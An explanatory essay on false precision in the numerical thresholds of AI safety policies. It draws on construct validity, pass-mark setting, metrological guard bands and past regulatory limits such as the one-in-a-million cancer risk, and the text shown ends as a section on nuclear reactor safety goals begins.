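# False precision in the numerical thresholds of AI safety policies

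## What makes a numerical safety threshold falsely precise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger precautions once AI progress reaches double its normal rate, if the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. The policy defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year, but there is no agreed way to measure the rate of progress.

A numerical threshold is an exact value of some quantity at which a policy requires, permits or forbids something. AI laws and company safety policies contain many of them. False precision means stating a value or cutoff more exactly than the available measurement can support. A familiar example is using too many digits, such as pacing out a room and reporting its length as 4.183 metres. The number of digits matters less for a threshold, which can be falsely precise even when it is a round number, because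 the policy treats values on either side of it differently. If duties begin at double a baseline, then 1.9 and 2.1 times the baseline have different consequences, and whoever applies the policy needs a measurement good enough to tell them apart.

### If-then commitments

Most company thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped introduce the idea of these frameworks.

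These frameworks make "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two decisions in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without additional safeguards. If it does, the company then asks whether the model is safe enough to release, or to train further, with those safeguards added. OpenAI's framework has two such capability levels. A model at "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development.

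With an if-then commitment, people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, and a company need not pay for heavy protections years early. But a company that cannot tell whether the condition has been met cannot tell whether it must apply the safeguards, and outsiders are even less able to tell.

Legislators have since built on the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "measurable" risk tiers from signatories. Among companies, Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely much more than most on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that produce a score.

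Anthropic loosened the consequences of crossing its thresholds when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone. But it still matters a good deal whether progress has doubled, because some firm consequences remain. A model past the threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such a model, it must get an outside review. Anthropic has also promised to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

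### What the numbers measure

Thresholds attach to several sorts of quantity:

- A compute threshold is a cutoff on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step.
- A capability threshold is a cutoff on what a model can do or help people do. Anthropic has one for models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of competitive.
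- A risk threshold is a cutoff on the probability of a harm, or on its probability and severity together. Aviation regulators use one when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.
- A threshold on the amount of harm ignores probability and asks only how bad an event is. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.
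- A time interval fixes how often or how soon a company must act. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months.

Risk is the quantity people care about most directly, but *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes it as the hardest to estimate, because there is little historical data on AI failures and AI may fail in ways nobody has seen. Compute is the easiest to measure but the furthest from any harm. The Forum presents capability thresholds, the most common type in company frameworks, as a compromise between risk and compute thresholds.

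### Arbitrary, imprecise, misdirected or unmeasured

An arbitrary cutoff is not falsely precise if it applies to a measurable quantity. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, since nothing special happens between 49 and 51, but a driver with a speedometer and police with a radar gun will nearly always agree on whether the car was over the limit. Anthropic's reporting interval is also arbitrary, since one could argue for two months or nine, but anyone can check the dates to see whether it was met.

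A measurement can be imprecise without being falsely precise. Suppose a cook must heat meat to 75 degrees and has a thermometer accurate to within two degrees. A reading of 76 leaves some doubt, but the size of the doubt is known, so the rule can allow for it with a guard band (a margin between the limit and the stricter value a measurement must meet). The imprecision becomes false precision only if someone ignores the two degrees and treats a reading of 76 as proof that the meat has reached 75.

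A threshold can also be falsely precise because it measures the wrong thing. A developer might count its training operations accurately and learn little about whether the model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk, since better algorithms can produce a high-risk system with less compute than previously thought necessary. A compute cutoff may therefore miss a small, dangerous model and flag a large, harmless one. The false precision lies in treating a model as safe because its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. The Forum advises using compute at most as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study.

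The doubled rate of AI progress fits none of these categories. It is an exact cutoff on a quantity with no agreed measurement procedure, so no one can state the measurement error. To get a number, someone has to choose which tests make up "aggregate capabilities", which years count as normal, and how much of any speed-up to credit to AI rather than to extra staff and computers. Reasonable people choose differently and get different answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the recent rate at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method of analysis. Even whether progress has sped up depends somewhat on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

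Under the definition above, a cutoff of this kind is falsely precise from the day it is written, however it is later used, which is the main reason for concentrating on it. The other problems have known remedies. A margin can account for an imprecise measurement, and a better proxy or a more modest interpretation of the result can address a misdirected one. But a margin is little help when its width would depend on the same disputed choices. More data may not resolve the dispute either. METR's staff had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence, and still wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the material Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Two honest assessors can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, and a less honest one can wait for the results and then pick the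 procedure that gives the verdict they want.

A numerical threshold without a procedure for applying it cannot settle whether a company has crossed it, but it still gives outsiders something definite to argue about. For example, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared METR's findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

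### From the feared harm to the cutoff

Policy writers start with a harm and arrive at a numerical threshold in several steps. For biological weapons, the harm is an attack that kills a great many people, and the relevant property of the model is whether it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. Nobody is going to test that directly, so testers use a proxy, something they can measure in its place, such as skill at answering questions about laboratory work. A test turns the proxy into a score, and a cutoff divides acceptable scores from unacceptable ones. This process of turning an abstract threshold into tests and rules that someone can check is called operationalization. Anthropic concedes in its policy's changelog that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

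A threshold can be wrong before anyone has tested anything. Choosing which property to measure for a given harm depends on a threat model, an account of how an attacker would get from the AI system to the disaster, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about such pathways. If the main obstacle for attackers is getting hold of materials, a threshold on scientific knowledge measures the wrong ability. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat the company had in mind. A threshold on capability alone also leaves out how a model is released, though the same model may be a much smaller risk behind a monitored service than as a file that anyone can download and modify.

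The choice of proxy raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on how much it helped novices in trials, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered questions in a public biology benchmark. These are three proxies for roughly the same worry, and there is no reason they should all lead to the same conclusion.

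The trials with novices measured uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. The result depends on the date of the tools used for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Microsoft compares against whatever is available now. A new model could show a large uplift by OpenAI's standard and hardly any by Microsoft's, even if it were tested on the same day with the same people.

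Much also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts or tools. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey contained a commitment to full elicitation.

A test can also be too easy. It is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If one model scores 97% and its much stronger successor scores 98%, the test no longer measures the difference between them, and it cannot show that the successor falls short of some higher danger level. *Wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, relays an Anthropic report in which the company described all of its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation.

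The last source of false precision is the cutoff. Suppose that experts average 70% on a set of laboratory questions and a company sets its threshold there. It would be surprising if a model that scored 71% could help a novice build a weapon and one that scored 69% could not. A second run of the same test might also reverse their order. The comparison of 71 with 70 is exact for test scores, but any conclusion about mass-casualty attacks drawn from it is also subject to errors from the threat model, the proxy and the elicitation, most of which nobody has quantified.

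### Numbers in a current policy

Anthropic's policy is a convenient example because it contains both checkable and uncheckable numbers. The table lists the main ones in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

| Quantity | Cutoff | Method of measurement in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities | Double the baseline rate | Definition of doubling, but no index and no procedure |
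| Period of past progress used for comparison | At least three model generations | None; no definition of a generation |
| Cost of replacing all research scientists and engineers with AI | Within a factor of 5 of competitive | None |
| Number of leading weapons specialists whose scarce expertise a model could replace | "Hundreds", as an example | None |
| Interval between risk reports | 3 to 6 months | Calendar |
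| Age of a risk report's coverage date at publication | At most 30 days | Calendar |
| Employees who receive the unredacted report | At least 200 | Headcount |
| Time for an outside reviewer to comment publicly | 30 days from receipt | Calendar |
| Time to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days from Anthropic's determination | Calendar, but no test for the determination |

The numbers that anyone could check concern dates and staff, while those that describe AI systems come with a definition or an example at best. Anthropic is fairly open about this. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it suggests that adding easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. The thirty-day deadline in the last row of the table is exact, but the clock starts only when Anthropic decides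 that an internal model poses risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed in public, and the policy contains no measure of "significantly".

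## What must be known about a measurement before a cutoff can be applied?

Schools and licensing boards used cutoffs for test scores, and inspectors checked scales against legal limits, long before AI policies had thresholds. Educational testers argued about whether a score means what its users think it means, and about who gets to set the passing score. Metrologists, who study measurement, worked out what to do when a reading falls close to a limit. Anyone applying an AI threshold faces these problems, and sometimes the more basic problem of whether the quantity has a definite value at all.

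### Construct validity

Psychologists introduced the term construct validity in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members explained the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Some tests are easy to check. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks can later compare their scores with how well they did the job, and a spelling test can be a fair sample of the words pupils should know. A test of anxiety is harder to check, because no single observation counts as anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl called this kind of attribute a "construct", meaning that testers postulate it and assume it affects test results. They held that testers must investigate construct validity whenever no outside criterion or defined body of content fully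 captures what they want to measure.

In one of their examples, a test score has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The figure needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, for example. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the score also has a correlation of 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. If an expected correlation fails to appear, however, the tester cannot tell whether the fault lies in this test, the other test or the idea of anxiety.

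A model's ability to help with a biological attack can't be measured directly, so it has to be inferred from a pattern of indirect results.

Validity also depends on what people do with a score. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that it is a property of what scores mean and the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. The same biology questions might be valid for comparing what two models know but not for deciding whether to release either. Messick described two threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as when a test of weapons skill contains only written questions and no troubleshooting of failed experiments. It can also measure something outside the construct. For example, a demanding answer format can make a capable model look weak, and a model that met the questions during training can look stronger than it is. Both threats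 can affect the same test, and they may push the score in opposite directions.

This leaves a tester with many possible kinds of evidence and little idea of which to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed tying the evidence to the details of the interpretation. The tester first writes down the claims on which an interpretation relies and then evaluates each one. Suppose a company decides that a model is safe to release because it scored 40% on a biology test with a cutoff of 50%. It is relying on at least these claims:

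- The graders marked the answers correctly.
- Another set of similar questions would have produced about the same score.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.
- Skill at such questions goes with being able to help in a real laboratory.
- A model below 50% adds too little risk to need further safeguards.

Careful marking and a long test support only the first two claims, and the decision fails if any of the other three is false.

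### How well do AI benchmarks hold up?

Jacobs and Wallach brought this way of thinking into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), they showed that algorithmic fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. They divided construct validity into seven parts, including whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. They treated reliability, the stability of scores across repeated measurements, separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which examines the use of language models to grade other models' work, attributes reduced reliability to random errors, which vary from one run to the next, and reduced validity to systematic errors, which bias the results.

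*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on AI tests. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each.

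Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets and another 27.0% did so in part. Convenient questions can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. AIME, a mathematics exam, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

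Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review covered published academic benchmarks, not the private tests that companies run for dangerous abilities, which may be better or worse. Still, people who publish a benchmark have good reason to mention evidence that it works, and nearly half mentioned none. A policy writer who borrows a published benchmark should therefore expect to do much of the validation from scratch. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) starts on this work by adapting two of the psychologists' checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The checks are whether a test agrees with tests of the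 same ability and whether it differs from tests of other abilities.

### The dispute over pass marks

Even if a test is valid, someone still has to choose the passing score. In the 1970s, some American states, including Oregon and New Jersey, wanted pupils to show "minimal competence" before they graduated from high school, which required a decision about what score was enough. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) reviewed the available methods for setting that score and concluded that all of them were either openly arbitrary or based on arbitrary premises. An article Glass published in 1978 made the argument widely known.

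Glass had been struck by how casually experts chose their numbers. One always required two-thirds of the answers to be correct because he thought of himself as fairly liberal, while another required 90% to show respect for excellence. Neither considered how hard the questions would be. Small changes in a question can greatly affect how many pupils get it right. On one reading test, 88% of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "girl" but only 56% "firm", although both items tested the same spelling pattern. A rule that pupils must get eight out of ten right would be easy to meet with questions like the first and hard with questions like the second.

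The Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, is a more careful way to arrive at a number. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, describes the procedure. Each judge imagines a person who is only just good enough to pass. The judge then goes through the test and estimates, for every question, the probability that this person would answer correctly. The sum of the probabilities is that judge's pass mark. If a judge gives the borderline candidate an 80% chance on each of ten questions, the pass mark is 8. With several judges, the organisers can take the average:

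pass mark = (1/J) × Σ p(j, i)

Here J is the number of judges, p(j, i) is judge j's probability for question i, and the sum runs over all judges and questions. If three judges' totals are 8.0, 7.1 and 6.2, the pass mark is 7.1, so a candidate needs eight correct answers.

Reporting a pass mark to a decimal place does not make it objective, because the mark can depend on the method used to set it. Glass cited an experiment in which eight judges set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional exam by two methods. They arrived at 69% with the Ebel method, which is close to Angoff's. In that method, judges group questions by difficulty and importance and estimate how a borderline candidate would do on each group. The same judges arrived at 46% with the Nedelsky method, in which they cross out the answers a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong and assume the candidate guesses among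 the rest. By Glass's rough calculation, about 7% of candidates would pass under the Ebel standard and 63% under the Nedelsky standard.

Glass also doubted that there was a true cutoff for the judges to find. Competence increases gradually, and whatever minimum typing speed someone proposes for secretaries, some slower typists will keep their jobs. Toxicologists once looked for a "minimal lethal dose" but gave up the idea because no dose kills every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none.

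The education researcher James Popham gave the standard reply, which is that pass marks depend on judgement but need not be capricious. "Arbitrary" can mean thoughtless, or it can mean that someone had to choose. On this view there is no true pass mark, though some processes for picking one are better than others. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) compares the process to due process in law, in that the organisers follow rules they have set out in advance and explain how they got the number. It also draws on Kane's distinction between the performance standard, the level of ability that is good enough for some purpose, and the passing score, the point on the scale that represents that level. A panel can argue about the standard and can also make mistakes in translating it into a score.

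Shepard accepted much of this reply but thought part of the criticism still held. People just above and just below a cutoff are almost indistinguishable, however carefully a panel chose the cutoff. A flawed standard is better than none only if someone has to make a pass-or-fail decision anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm from mistakes.

For AI models, the first of these conditions often holds, because a company must either release a model or hold it back. But the judges on an Angoff panel would have little experience to draw on. Medical examiners have met many barely competent doctors, while nobody has seen a model that is just barely able to help a novice build a weapon. Using the average score of human experts as the cutoff doesn't solve this problem. Glass noted that California did something similar when it set the pass mark of a school-leaving exam at the median score of graduating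 seniors. Such a cutoff shows how a candidate compares with a group, but not how much ability is enough, or too much.

AI companies could at least document their reasons, as examiners do. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument and found no rigorous justification for its numbers. The policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, but gave no reason why the line should not be ten times higher or lower. Kasirzadeh warned that unexplained numbers are easier for interested parties to manipulate.

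Glass advised judging change instead of absolute levels, since people who disagree about whether a reading score is good will usually agree that a higher one is better. But he admitted that someone would still have to say how much change was enough. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate of progress is a cutoff on change, so it has the same problem.

### Decision rules and guard bands

Metrologists take the limit as given and ask what to do with an uncertain reading. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), also known as JCGM 106, is their main international guide on the subject. It calls for a documented decision rule that specifies how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item.

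Under the simplest rule, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. When a reading is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, so people who use this rule usually also limit how uncertain the measurement can be. In one version for checking measuring instruments, the uncertainty (taken as two standard deviations) may be at most a third of the error that the law permits. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British body that accredits laboratories, explains why a simple pass criterion cannot be a valid decision rule by itself.

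A tester can wrongly pass an item that breaks the limit, which metrologists call the consumer's risk, or wrongly fail one that meets it, the producer's risk. A guard band, the gap between the limit and the acceptance point, makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. If wrongly passing an item is worse, the tester sets the acceptance point inside the limit. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties and normally distributed errors, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit.

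If a wrong fail is worse than a wrong pass, the tester moves the acceptance point the other way. OIML gives the example of a road with a limit of 100 km/h and a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or higher. For exams, *How to Set Standards* recommends adding 1.65 standard errors to the pass mark if the examiner wants to pass only people who have definitely passed, and subtracting the same amount if the examiner wants to fail only people who have definitely failed.

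AI policies make this choice too, usually in words. A policy that requires safeguards unless the company can rule out a dangerous ability resembles the first kind of guard band. One that requires safeguards only after clear evidence of danger treats the model like the driver. The metrologists' mathematics can show the consequences of either choice but not which mistake is worse, a judgment OIML leaves to business or policy.

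The method has three preconditions. The item must have a single measurable property, defined well enough to have what the guide describes as "an essentially unique true value". The tester must be able to describe the uncertainty of the result, for example as a probability distribution, and must already have corrected for every recognised significant systematic error.

### A test with 100 items

Suppose a policy forbids releasing a model that fails on 50% or more of a certain class of harmful requests, where failing means giving help it should have refused. (A real limit would presumably be lower, but 50% keeps the arithmetic simple.) Testers pick 100 such requests at random. The model's true failure rate is 45%, so it is below the limit.

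If a model's true failure rate is 45%, the number of failures in a 100-trial test follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a slightly unfair coin. Its average is 45 and its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. The limit of 50 failures is only one standard deviation above the average, so the model reaches or exceeds it in roughly 18% of runs. The opposite mistake is also common. A model with a true failure rate of 55% breaks the limit, but it would record fewer than 50 failures in about 13% of runs.

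To protect the public from the second mistake, the testers can add a guard band. For a model exactly at the limit, the standard uncertainty of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A guard band of twice that is 10 points, so a model now passes only with 40 failures or fewer. A model with a true rate of 50% would pass in just under 3% of runs, slightly above the guide's 2.3% because failures come in whole numbers. But the model with a true rate of 45%, which is acceptable, would also pass in only 18% of runs.

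A larger test reduces both problems. The table shows how results for the model with a true failure rate of 45% change as the number of items grows.

| Items in the test | Standard uncertainty at the limit | Chance of a result at or over 50% | Highest passing result with guard band | Chance of passing with guard band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 18% | 40% | 18% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 2.5% | 45% | 52% |
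| 1,000 | 1.6 points | Less than 0.1% | 46.8% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | Practically zero | 49% | Practically 100% |

The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. With 1,000 items, the guard band is only about 3 points wide, and the acceptable model nearly always passes.

These figures apply to the whole class of requests that the policy covers only if the testers drew their sample at random from that class. If they took whatever requests were easy to find, as was done for many of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, the figures show only how much the result would vary with more requests of that kind.

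A larger test also does not correct for weak elicitation. Suppose the testers used plain requests, and a determined attacker with better prompts could make the same model fail 60% of the time. The model is now well over the limit, but the testers still measure a failure rate of about 45%. Random variation would lead the test to flag the model in 18% of runs with 100 items, but in fewer than 0.1% of runs with 1,000. The larger test is therefore more likely to give the wrong result, and a guard band based on the number of items is far too narrow to cover the 15-point gap.

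A badly chosen test has the same effect. If real attackers succeed through long conversations, a test of 10,000 single messages gives a precise success rate for single messages but doesn't measure the risk from those conversations.

Laboratories look for systematic errors by measuring something they already know. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory screens animals for the steroid nandrolone, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. It first tests ten clean samples to which it has added a known amount of the drug. It finds no significant bias and a standard deviation of 0.20, so it calculates that a reading of 2.37 or more justifies suspicion with 95% confidence. To do the same for a model, testers would have to know in advance how often it fails under the best possible attack, which is what they are trying to find out. They can compare weaker and stronger elicitation to see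 how much the result changes, but this gives only a lower bound on the error, since an attacker may know a trick that they do not.

### Fixing a quantity and its instrument together

In the example, there was a true failure rate to find once someone had specified the requests and the attacker. For some quantities in AI policies, nobody has yet specified enough for there to be a true value. The history of temperature shows how scientists can start without a well-defined quantity and end up with a sound measurement.

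Before thermometers existed, people could feel that some things were hotter than others. To make a thermometer, they needed a substance that changes regularly with temperature. Mercury expands when heated, but to check that it expands by the same amount for every degree, they would have needed another way to measure temperature. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. Scientists need to know something about a quantity to tell which instrument measures it correctly, but they need the instrument to learn about the quantity.

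*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how scientists developed reliable thermometers. They first settled on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, which was difficult because water does not always boil at quite the same temperature. Thermometers with different liquids could then agree at both points and still disagree in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming a theory of heat, by testing how closely thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. Thermodynamics later supplied a scale that does not depend on any particular substance. At each stage, scientists used an imperfect standard to build a better one,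 then used the new standard to correct the old.

Cronbach and Meehl had used the same history to encourage psychologists. Thermometers were first judged against the sense of touch, which was a poor criterion. People now trust a thermometer over touch because observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat.

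Measurement of AI progress is at a much earlier stage than measurement of temperature. Researchers have benchmark scores, estimates of how long a task a model can complete, and the impressions of staff who work with the models, which are roughly like judging temperature by touch. These mostly rank newer models above older ones, but a cutoff at double the usual rate of progress also requires a scale on which a step of a given size represents the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top.

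Suppose that the best models in four successive years can complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Measured in hours, the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is doubling every year. Measured in doublings, the gain is the same each year, so progress has not sped up. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one, but this does not settle whether progress has doubled. The first two gains total 3 hours and the third is 4 hours, which is more than two years' worth in hours but only one year's worth in doublings. The data and both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the two scales are spaced differently, as with the two thermometers that matched only at their fixed points.

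A guard band doesn't help here, because the guide's first precondition, that the quantity being measured has an essentially unique true value, is not met. Something like Regnault's test might help. Researchers could build several indices in the same way from different sets of tasks and check whether they agree on when progress sped up and by how much. The wide spread of METR's estimates for Anthropic suggests that such agreement will not come soon.

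A policy writer who does not want to wait can define the quantity in the policy itself. The policy would name an index, a scale and a set of baseline years in advance, and define the rate of progress as whatever they show. Anyone could then check whether the rate had doubled, but the measure would lose construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a researcher who defines an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate. That is easy to check, but it leaves out how much energy the animal has used in the meantime. An index of AI progress would leave things out too, and its developers would have to revise it as they learned more, as scientists did with the temperature scale. Those revisions took generations. They were also easier to agree on, because few of the people comparing thermometers stood to lose much if one type read higher than another, whereas an AI company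 choosing an index may already know which one would put it over the threshold.

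## How did other regulators set numerical limits on risk, and could they check them?

Regulators often have to set a limit before anyone has a good way to measure what it applies to, whereas the scientists who built the temperature scale could wait for better instruments. American agencies set such limits for cancer-causing chemicals, nuclear reactors and passenger aircraft. Each limit was on the probability of an event too rare to count, so someone had to calculate whether a product met it, using assumptions that nobody could fully test.

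### A one-in-a-million risk of cancer

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries. The secretary of health advised people not to buy any, and the panic nearly ruined the growers. The health department wanted to know which such substances were safe and in what amounts, so the National Cancer Institute asked Nathan Mantel, one of its statisticians, how many laboratory animals it takes to show that a substance is safe.

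In a 1961 article, Mantel and Ray Bryan needed a definition of "safe" and assumed, for the sake of discussion, that it meant a one-in-100-million chance of developing cancer. Kelly (1991) quoted Mantel as saying of the figure, "We just pulled it out of a hat," and traced its later history in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the number for a narrow purpose. Under a 1958 law, farmers could give certain carcinogenic drugs to livestock only if no residue remained in the food. Whether a chemist finds a residue depends on how sensitive the test is, so the agency had to set a minimum sensitivity. Its 1973 proposal used Mantel and Bryan's risk of one in 100 million, and its final rule of 1977 used one in a million. The commissioner had asked for public comment on the threshold, but the agency received only two comments on the proposed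 rules. The FDA described a one-in-a-million lifetime risk as "essentially zero", meaning it would not investigate anything smaller. It also stated that the figure was not an acceptable level of residues in meat.

Other agencies came to use the one-in-a-million figure as that. In 1991 Kelly, a toxicology consultant, searched the literature and telephoned federal and state agencies, the White House, Greenpeace and two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), among others. No official Kelly reached at an agency that used the number knew where it came from. One guessed that it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed that one in a million "sounded like such a nice phrase".

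The EPA's own rules were looser than commonly believed. Its 1990 plan for cleaning up hazardous waste sites gave a range of generally acceptable lifetime risks, from one in 10,000 to one in a million. One in a million was the "point of departure" for choosing a target at each site, and the plan allowed risks above one in 10,000 in some circumstances. A lawyer who helped draft the plan defended the range, arguing that a single strict value would have ruled out many cleanup methods before anyone had compared them.

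Estimating such a risk is harder than choosing the limit. Researchers give animals large doses, because small ones would cause too few tumours to notice, and then use a formula to estimate the risk at the doses people receive. Suppose a dose gives tumours to 10% of the animals. The simplest formula makes risk proportional to dose, so a risk of one in a million requires a dose 100,000 times smaller. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, the dose need only be about 316 times smaller. Mantel and Bryan's formula assumes that animals' tolerance follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where each standard deviation is a tenfold change in dose. A risk of 10% is 1.28 standard deviations below the middle of the curve and one in a million is 4.75 below it. The difference is 3.47 standard deviations, so the dose must be 10^3.47, or about 3,000, times smaller.

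| Formula | Tumours expected in 50 animals at a third of the test dose | Dose with a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk proportional to dose | 1.7 | 1/100,000 of the test dose |
| Bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 2.0 | About 1/3,000 |
| Risk proportional to dose squared | 0.6 | About 1/316 |

All three formulas fit the original experiment, and a second experiment with 50 animals at a third of the dose would probably not distinguish between them. Yet the permitted doses differ by a factor of more than 300. In this example, the choice of formula affects the permitted dose more than the choice of limit does. Under the bell-curve formula, relaxing the limit from one in 100 million to one in a million raises the permitted dose about sevenfold, while switching from the bell-curve formula to the proportional one lowers it by a factor of more than 30.

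Regulators dealt with this cautiously, by comparing an upper-bound estimate of the risk with one in a million. Kelly points out that the actual risk may be much lower. The margin between the estimate and the actual risk works like a guard band of unknown width.

Kelly mainly objected that the country had spent billions of dollars pursuing a standard that no one had justified. She compared it to a rule that treats a car moving at one mile per hour as stationary, which someone then mistakes for a highway speed limit. Agencies also applied the one-in-a-million standard unevenly. Target risks for arsenic differed by a factor of a million between EPA regulations, and sites that had supposedly all met the standard had very different amounts of contamination left. Kelly cites a review by Travis and colleagues of 132 federal decisions, which found that agencies in practice accepted a risk of about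 one in 10,000.

A threshold can be reasonable even if it is unexplained, and the FDA's original use of one in a million is easier to defend than Kelly's title suggests. If even a pessimistic estimate of a risk falls below one in a million, an official can reasonably move on to something else, however crude the estimate. An estimate above that level doesn't establish that the risk is significant, because it may be high only as a result of pessimistic assumptions. New Jersey's guidance for waste incinerators reflected this difference. It treated risks below one in a million as negligible and risks above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and left everything in between to be judged case by case.

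### Safety goals for nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. Regulators had no method for calculating the risk from a whole nuclear plant until a federal study produced one in 1975. Before then, they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and required designs that could cope with them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two official inquiries told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

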